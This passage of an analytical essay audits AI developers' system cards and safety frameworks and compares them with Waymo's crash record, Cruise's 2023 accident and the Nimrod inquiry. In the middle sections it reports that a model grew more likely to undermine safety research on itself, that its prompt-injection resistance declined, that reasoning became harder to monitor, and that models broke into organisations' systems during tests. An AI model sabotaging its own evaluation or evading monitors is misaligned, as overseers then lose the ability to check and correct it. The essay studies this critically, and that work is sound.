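He found the same gap in hacking. OpenAI concluded that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been enough.

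The companies may have been right about the danger, since a model can beat a virologist on a written test and still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that existing tests require neither long-term memory nor continuous learning, so a high score may mean little in practice. A company that believes this should say so and name the evidence it relies on instead, because a test plays no part in a decision that no score would have changed.

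Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models because of poor elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests hadn't shown this.

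The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). A criminal who can check whether the code works can keep trying. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts.

Stein-Perlman calls these elicitation examples "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that readers can't conclude much from a low score without knowing how the tests were run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, partly to address such gaps. It criticises claims that a model scores "above human average" when the company doesn't define how expert the humans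 were.

### If the model had been unsafe

The writer nostalgebraist raised a more general doubt about Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, asking whether Anthropic would have seen and published much the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned.

Readers can apply the likelihood ratio from the previous section to a whole document. If a safe model would get a reassuring card 95% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time (invented figures), a reader who was 50% sure that the model was safe should be only 54% sure after reading the card, regardless of its length.

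The question applies mainly to the pages on the model's behaviour, since a deceptive model could behave well during tests. Anthropic's answer for Claude 4 was that its case for safety depended on the model's limited capabilities, not on the 30 pages it had written about alignment, as Stein-Perlman points out in the comments under his post. But the same question applies to the capability tests, and a company can answer it only by stating which results would have stopped the release or required stronger safeguards.

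### Tracing three conclusions

An engineer can check a conclusion in a system card by tracing it back through the test, the number of runs, the elicitation, the threshold, and the rule that turns the result into a decision. Three of Anthropic's conclusions from 2025 and 2026 show where this gets difficult.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not pose a catastrophic risk through hacking, and it named two sets of tests as the key indicators. In the first, the model solved the only easy network challenge and one of three medium ones. If those three were a random sample of medium challenges, the model might still be able to solve as many as 86% of them overall (the 95% upper bound). For the second set, Anthropic did not report how many of the three practice networks Opus 4 passed, only that it generally did better on all three than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two. Stein-Perlman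 found Anthropic's reasoning from these results to its conclusion very unclear.

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could work independently enough to need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the model's system card, describes a task with a threshold of a 100-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 far exceeded it, achieving a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold (software that helps a model work through a task). Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore stated the test, the threshold and at least some of the elicitation.

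Anthropic released the model under the lower level anyway. According to the post, its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own people and on their general impressions. Anthropic openly described this as a "gray zone" in which it could no longer straightforwardly rule out the higher level. Staff who use a model every day may well know more about its limits than a benchmark can show, but they also work for the company that wants to release it. And if a model can exceed a threshold without changing the release decision, the threshold does not really determine that decision.

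In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than its Mythos 5 model, and therefore gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This reasoning works if the protections on Opus 4.8 would also be enough for a model as dangerous as Mythos 5, so readers checking it need to know what Anthropic concluded about those two models.

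Comparisons like this save a lot of testing, and they are sound if somebody has shown that the older model was safe enough. They become risky when developers compare each model with the one before. If every release is 10% more dangerous than the last, a difference small enough to pass as "similar", the danger nearly doubles in seven releases (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). Stein-Perlman made a related objection to Anthropic's repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, since a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

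### The headline and the details

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, audited Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model released in June 2026. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team, led by Michael Riegler, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not evaluate the models.

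Its sharpest criticism concerns safety results that got worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all this in the card, but the Simula researchers thought it did so quietly, underneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5.

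In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the model's misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This can be true despite the sevenfold rise. If an assessment averages 50 kinds of bad behaviour that each occur 1% of the time, and one of them rises to 7%, the average only rises to 1.12%. An engineer would want to investigate that change, but the average hides it. On the other hand, "seven times more likely" sounds alarming whether the rate went from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers need the two rates as well as the ratio.

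The complaint about presentation is weaker for self-harm. Anthropic wrote in the card's opening summary that the models performed similarly to earlier ones on this topic, then disclosed the regressions two sentences later. It added that it had largely fixed the problem on claude.ai, its own chat service, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. An engineer would ask whether the fix protects users of other products, because a company that builds a counselling app on the same model writes its own system prompt and can't assume that the fix covers its app.

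The Simula researchers also criticised two choices that seemed specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. The researchers thought it still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic had also, as a safeguard, reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Outside testers might mistake the weakened answers for the model's real ability.

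Commentators also objected to the hidden safeguard concerning the development of frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the card, called it "the elephant in the room". Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that an Opus model takes over when someone triggers it, and listed the change in the card's changelog.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the tests

Simula's team found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use. The team considered this common across the industry.

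*Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, reported by 19 organisations, and found that 202 left out at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. Three organisations had tested GPT-5 on the same set of maths problems and got scores from 84.7% to 98.9%, so the highest error rate was about 14 times the lowest. Most of the 213 results came from tests of ability, not safety, but a difference that large in a measured failure rate could easily determine whether a safeguard meets its target.

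A reader may not be able to tell which version of a model the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5, which is among the most detailed documents in its sample. The card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI didn't specify which dated version it had tested. A hospital that wanted to rely on the published failure rates couldn't be sure they applied to the version it was buying. Because test results cover only the version tested, the omission weakens every safety figure in the card, though OpenAI could fix it by adding a date.

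### Promises and grades

Other auditors have scored the frameworks that companies use to make these decisions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined whether the safety levels in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy measured catastrophic risk and whether different assessors would assign a model to the same level. She identified six problems. For example, Anthropic had not rigorously justified the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, and several models that were each below the threshold might exceed it when used together. She also found no adequate way to hold the company accountable if it wrongly classified a dangerous model as safe.

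*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against a list of criteria. On transparency about test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest score was 0%. The scores measure what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. For example, Google DeepMind lost marks for not committing to publish its results, but it did publish a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its framework.

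All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Without such a commitment, a reader who sees no bad news from outside testers can't tell whether the testers found none or the company left it out. To its credit, Anthropic included the AI Security Institute's unfavourable finding about Mythos 5 in its card.

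The best-known audit grades whole companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table gives the overall results and the grades in the two areas closest to safety engineering:

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
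|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The reviewers complained that even the leading companies often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. They said OpenAI's leaders should not be able to override its internal safety advisers. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Safety engineers make similar criticisms, although the panel consisted of AI researchers, governance experts and the head of an advocacy group.

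The gaps between the groups in the table are large, but the individual letter grades are less reliable. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, and the institute evidently rounds down. Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02. The headline that no company got above a C+ depends on Anthropic's 0.04-point shortfall. If all seven reviewers graded every area, a single reviewer who marked Anthropic a third of a grade higher throughout would have raised its score to about 2.70.

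The overall grade also combines indicators as different as watermarking, military use and whistleblower protection, and companies can earn credit for answering the institute's own survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A hospital choosing a triage model wouldn't learn much from either the overall grade or the risk assessment column, though the column would be more useful.

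Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models, because those customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer runs the service, but it doesn't explain Mistral's F for risk assessment, since a company that can't recall a model after release has more reason to test it first.

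### What the developers can say

System cards have become much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 124 pages in 2025, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 a year later. Companies also publish results that make them look bad. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about the risk.

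*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found progress at all three leading developers. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of a normal release, how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch bad behaviour. It then reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become notably harder to monitor. Google DeepMind published detailed results of the same kind for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also published detailed results, but it used different definitions, so the companies are hard to compare. Two authors assigned the audit's scores after consulting outside researchers, and they warn that the exact rankings are only indicative.

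Longer cards don't necessarily contain better arguments. Samadi thinks a very thorough report can make readers confident before they understand its limits, and a 319-page card can still omit an explanation of why a score is low enough.

Developers also have reasons to keep some things secret. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's design and training. The safety reason is strong for some test material. A company that published its questions about making a pathogen would reveal which steps are difficult, and later models might learn the answers in training. But safety doesn't justify withholding most of what the auditors found missing. An attacker gains little from knowing the date of the tested version or how many attempts the model had. Stein-Perlman asks companies to explain how they interpret their results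 and what would change their minds, which he thinks "should be easy".

The biggest limitation of these audits is that a company may have done work it never published, such as writing a careful decision rule. Auditors who score documents usually have to count missing information as failure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, found "no relevant evidence" that Stability AI included AI in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, so it gave the company no point. The Future of Life Institute tried to fill such gaps with its survey, but four of the nine companies didn't answer.

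Audits can also err in a company's favour, because a developer could state its test, number of runs and threshold clearly and still have chosen a test that misses the danger. Someone has to run other tests to find that out. Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, published in August 2026, advised organisations not to treat system cards as independent assurance, and to test models in their own setting before any high-risk use.

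The team tested 21 models without the filters and other safeguards that a real service would normally add. One model simulated a user who opened with a realistic request and then kept pushing, and a second model graded the replies. The team ran each test ten times per model. When the simulated user confidently made false claims in the hardest medical cases, 85–92% of the replies were critical failures. Many of the models had answered correctly at first and changed their answer under pressure, so a test that stopped after the first question would have recorded a pass.

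## Safety claims for driverless cars and the road record

Auditors can compare a developer's safety claims about driverless cars with what happened after release, which they can rarely do for claims in system cards. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published its approach to safety cases, and US regulators require it to report its crashes. Its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into roadworks, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

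### A standard without a pass mark

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a safety standard for fully autonomous vehicles. It worked with Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the industry's best-known critics. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the 281-page document covers how a company should argue that its vehicle is safe, and is not itself a test.

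UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk (Underwriters Laboratories, *Intent and key principles*). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case". The company that writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. UL 4600 requires the company to state and defend its definition, but leaves open who should set the threshold.

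Carmakers who follow the older standard ISO 26262 usually check that no single hazard poses too much risk. UL 4600 recommends also adding the risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Collman and colleagues made the same point about the threats that Anthropic considered one at a time.

UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking their safety case after launch, using safety performance indicators. If a case claims that the car stays stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, the company could count every time a car moves too early. A rising count would show that part of the argument had failed, even if nobody had been hurt. According to UL Solutions, the third edition, published in March 2023, defined one form of indicator more precisely and added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident. Seven months later, the way a Cruise robotaxi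 behaved after a crash in San Francisco showed why those requirements were needed.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from ISO 26262, which defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't test a car directly against that definition, so Waymo breaks the claim down.

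*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's approach as layered, credible and dynamic. The layers are the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. A failed sensor is a problem with the architecture, running a red light is a problem with driving behaviour, and sending cars out during a flood warning is partly a problem with operations. Waymo identifies hazards in each layer and sets acceptance criteria that new software must meet before release. "Credible" means that a separate check, called a Case Credibility Assessment, examines whether the argument and evidence deserve belief. "Dynamic" means that the company keeps revising the safety case as it learns from the road.

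One of Waymo's pre-release tests compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. For example, engineers might simulate a child running out from behind a van and compare how the software and this driver respond. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone.

Outsiders know much less about Waymo's safety case than about its crash figures. Journals have peer-reviewed the company's crash studies, and anyone can download the data behind them. Waymo has published its method for building the safety case, but not a complete case with all the evidence. It describes the case as an independent analysis of its release process, but the outside audit it cites covers only its remote assistance programme. Nobody outside the company has published a claim-by-claim review of Waymo's case like the one that exists for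 Google DeepMind's.

Waymo says it must use the safety case to determine whether its cars are safe enough before releasing them. It presents the later crash record as a check on whether that process worked, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

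Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs. Finally, it raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

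Waymo's staff wrote the studies that established this method. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its July preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

They dealt with unreported crashes by narrowing the robotaxi count instead. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including the doubtful ones, and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers agreed on each one, or all three settled it by discussion.

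The table compares the two sets of results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for Waymo's figures are rough calculations from its published counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes, 271 million miles | Teoh and colleagues: crashes worth reporting to police, 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% fewer (79–85%) | 68% fewer (60–75%) |
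| Intersection, or side-on and angled | 96% fewer (94–98%) | 61% fewer (41–74%) |
| Front-to-rear | 48% fewer (36–58%) | 70% fewer (53–81%) |
| Single vehicle | 97% fewer (90–100%) | 85% fewer (60–94%) |
| Pedestrian | 93% fewer (84–97%) | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |
| Cyclist | 86% fewer (74–94%) | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't have to match. The IIHS figure in the cyclist row is based on only three crashes, so it is less alarming than it looks. Waymo's newer data has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 for human drivers.

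Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What the comparison leaves out

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, questions both the comparisons with human drivers and the companies' reliance on remote staff.

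In San Francisco, the choice of human benchmark greatly affects the comparison. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets that its cars use. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and use the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the first method and about 76% fewer by the second. But when Teoh and colleagues counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was only 35%. The direction of these results is more reliable than any particular percentage.

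A passenger might prefer a comparison with taxi drivers, because they are usually sober. Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed for that. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims for its cars with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

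Another doubt is that empty cars can explain part of the reduction in injuries, since they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain a similar reduction in violent crashes.

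Remote staff are harder to account for. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can ask a person for more information. Waymo says it designed the system this way from the beginning, and that the outside audit found that the programme follows industry best practice. The crash figures fairly describe the cars and staff together, which is what a passenger cares about, but they don't show how the cars would behave if thousands needed help at once. Waymo's cars have stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut, and Koopman and Widen describe Cruise cars stranded together when a concert overloaded the mobile network. A fleet with an excellent average record could still fail all at once in an earthquake. Publishing the number of requests for help per mile would let outsiders judge how much the fleet depends on its staff.

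The crash figures also cover only some roads. Waymo excludes freeways because it hasn't driven enough on them to make a comparison.

### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to tell whether its cars reduce deaths, and it doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary roads. At that rate, they would have been in about one over the 50 million Waymo miles in that study. The researchers found no fatal Waymo crashes, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

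Over Waymo's 271 million miles, average human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet with half that rate would be in about three, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would still have about a 15% chance of being in three or fewer. Waymo's mileage has now almost reached the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths and a system that doesn't change.

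Waymo changes its system often, but it combines crash data from all software versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but a new version could introduce a fault that barely changes the total.

Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars will prevent many deaths that human drivers would cause, but because the simulation only covers crashes that happened to human drivers, it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

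### Why a better average isn't enough

Koopman and his co-author Widen, a law professor, object to judging safety by averages. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis cut the total to 50, but 40 of those are pedestrians. Pedestrians are now twice as likely to die so that people in cars can be safer. Many people would reject that exchange even though it saves 50 lives, and a single figure for the reduction in deaths would hide it.

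Koopman and Widen also argue that a good record doesn't excuse negligence. A driver who runs a stop sign and hits someone can't defend herself by pointing to thirty years without an accident. One carmaker had to recall driver-assistance software programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if this prevented more rear-end collisions than it caused injuries, Koopman and Widen think people would rightly refuse to accept a machine that breaks the law by design.

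Some harm never appears in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, 11 of them near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. A car that freezes in front of a fire engine can delay help to someone who needs it without causing a crash.

Koopman and Widen therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. Lower overall risk would usually be one of them. Others might limit the risk to pedestrians or require a car to clear the lane for a fire engine, whatever crash risk its software calculates.

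In Waymo's record, crashes that injure pedestrians have fallen by even more than injury crashes overall, so its cars don't seem to have shifted risk onto people on foot. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but they don't include the harm done when one of its cars delays an ambulance.

The best argument against adding constraints is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing cars slightly better than human drivers early would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. If a fleet really prevents 80% of injuries, taking it off the road over a fault that has hurt nobody would do more harm than good. But regulators usually can restrict a fleet without removing it, for example by barring the cars from one kind of road, or from school routes at certain hours.

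### School buses, floods and roadworks

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Starting in August 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall filing, in which Waymo explained that it had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could calculate that a car waiting behind or beside a bus was in the way, and move the car.

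An analyst using STPA would recognise this fault. The danger came from combining two sensible rules, stopping for the bus and keeping out of its way, even though nothing had broken.

The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which a student was still crossing. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars now performed "better than human drivers in this important area" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). That may be true, since people also pass school buses illegally, but to show it, Waymo would need to publish the number of violations per school bus encountered for both its cars and human drivers.

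In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

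Waymo's problems with roadworks followed a similar course. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove onto closed stretches of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). It kept its cars off freeways while it made corrections. After they returned, three of them entered a construction zone near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

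California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt, and suspended freeway driving in other states as well. It then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) notes that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway-lane problem.

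Waymo had also recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. In January, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened inquiries. NHTSA also began investigating Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

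These problems count against the broader claim in Waymo's safety case, though they don't contradict its crash statistics, which measure injuries on surface streets. Waymo claims to establish before each release that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and NHTSA acts when it finds a defect "posing an unreasonable risk to safety". Waymo can fairly reply that it expects to find faults after launch and correct them. That reply is convincing for the first school bus violation, but much less so for violations that continue after the company has announced a fix.

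### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision, but a car that has just hit a pedestrian should not move until someone knows where she is. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event. The first collision was unusual, but a hazard analysis that covered what happens after a crash could have identified the danger of moving the car.

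The day after the accident, Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and NHTSA and tried to show them a video of it. Internet problems kept some of the officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video and didn't point out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and its early statements to the press.

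The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise was paying for the report, which may have influenced its findings, although it criticised the company severely. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

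Cruise had promoted its cars as safer than human drivers on average. Outsiders still can't check this properly, because the company didn't publish mileage as Waymo does. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate from them. Even a good average safety record wouldn't have helped the DMV much, because the agency had to decide whether to trust Cruise's account of its own accidents, and every other figure from the company depended on that trust.

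### Why a chatbot has no miles

Researchers can compare the safety of robotaxis and human drivers by their crashes per mile. Miles measure exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur. Without it, a crash count is hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because it had put many more cars on the road, but its crash rate fell.

Exposure is difficult to measure even for cars, because US regulators don't require companies to report their mileage nationally. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate total driverless mileage from milestones Waymo publicized and two differing estimates of its market share. On that basis, harmful incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, but their number nearly doubled because the cars drove about 3.3 times as far. *AI Incident Monitoring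 through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone, and warned against comparing the result too closely with human crash rates.

Nobody has agreed on which unit of use to count for a general-purpose model. A conversation might be one question about a recipe or six hours of advice about a divorce. Suppose an updated coding agent takes ten times as many steps per task and damages something in twice as many tasks. The developer could truthfully publish that harm per task has doubled or that harm per step has fallen by 80%.

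Often there is also no human baseline. The invented hospital could compare missed emergencies with and without its triage model, because nurses did the job before, and it could measure exposure by the number of patients. But no person has ever held millions of private conversations a day on every subject, so there is no human rate of harm to compare with a public chatbot's. A developer could compare the chatbot with doctors on medical questions and lawyers on legal ones, but would still have to decide how to combine the results and how to account for people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

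A crash also leaves a damaged car and usually someone who wants to make an insurance claim. But if a man stops taking his medicine after talking to a chatbot, his doctor may never learn why. A developer could therefore record very little harm either because its product is safe or because nobody connected the harm to the product.

Safety claims about the catastrophes that safety frameworks focus on are even harder to test. Americans drive trillions of miles a year, so researchers know the human death rate well, but Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to settle whether its cars reduce that rate. Nobody has a comparable record of engineered pandemics or of AI systems escaping their developers' control. A developer that has never had such an accident is like a robotaxi company when nobody knows how many miles its cars have driven or how often people crash on the same roads.

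## What accident and incident investigations reveal

A single accident can test a safety claim, even when nobody has counted the miles or conversations that went well. An investigator asks what people had claimed, which assumption behind the claim was false, and why nobody noticed in time. Charles Haddon-Cave did this for the British military aircraft lost in 2006, which had a full safety case. Asking the same questions helps explain how AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers during tests in 2026.

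### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had escaped onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In that report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

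The engineers had listed the fire as Hazard H73, but BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the *Review*'s executive summary, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately didn't disclose how much was missing. The summary adds that the ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable", and that QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

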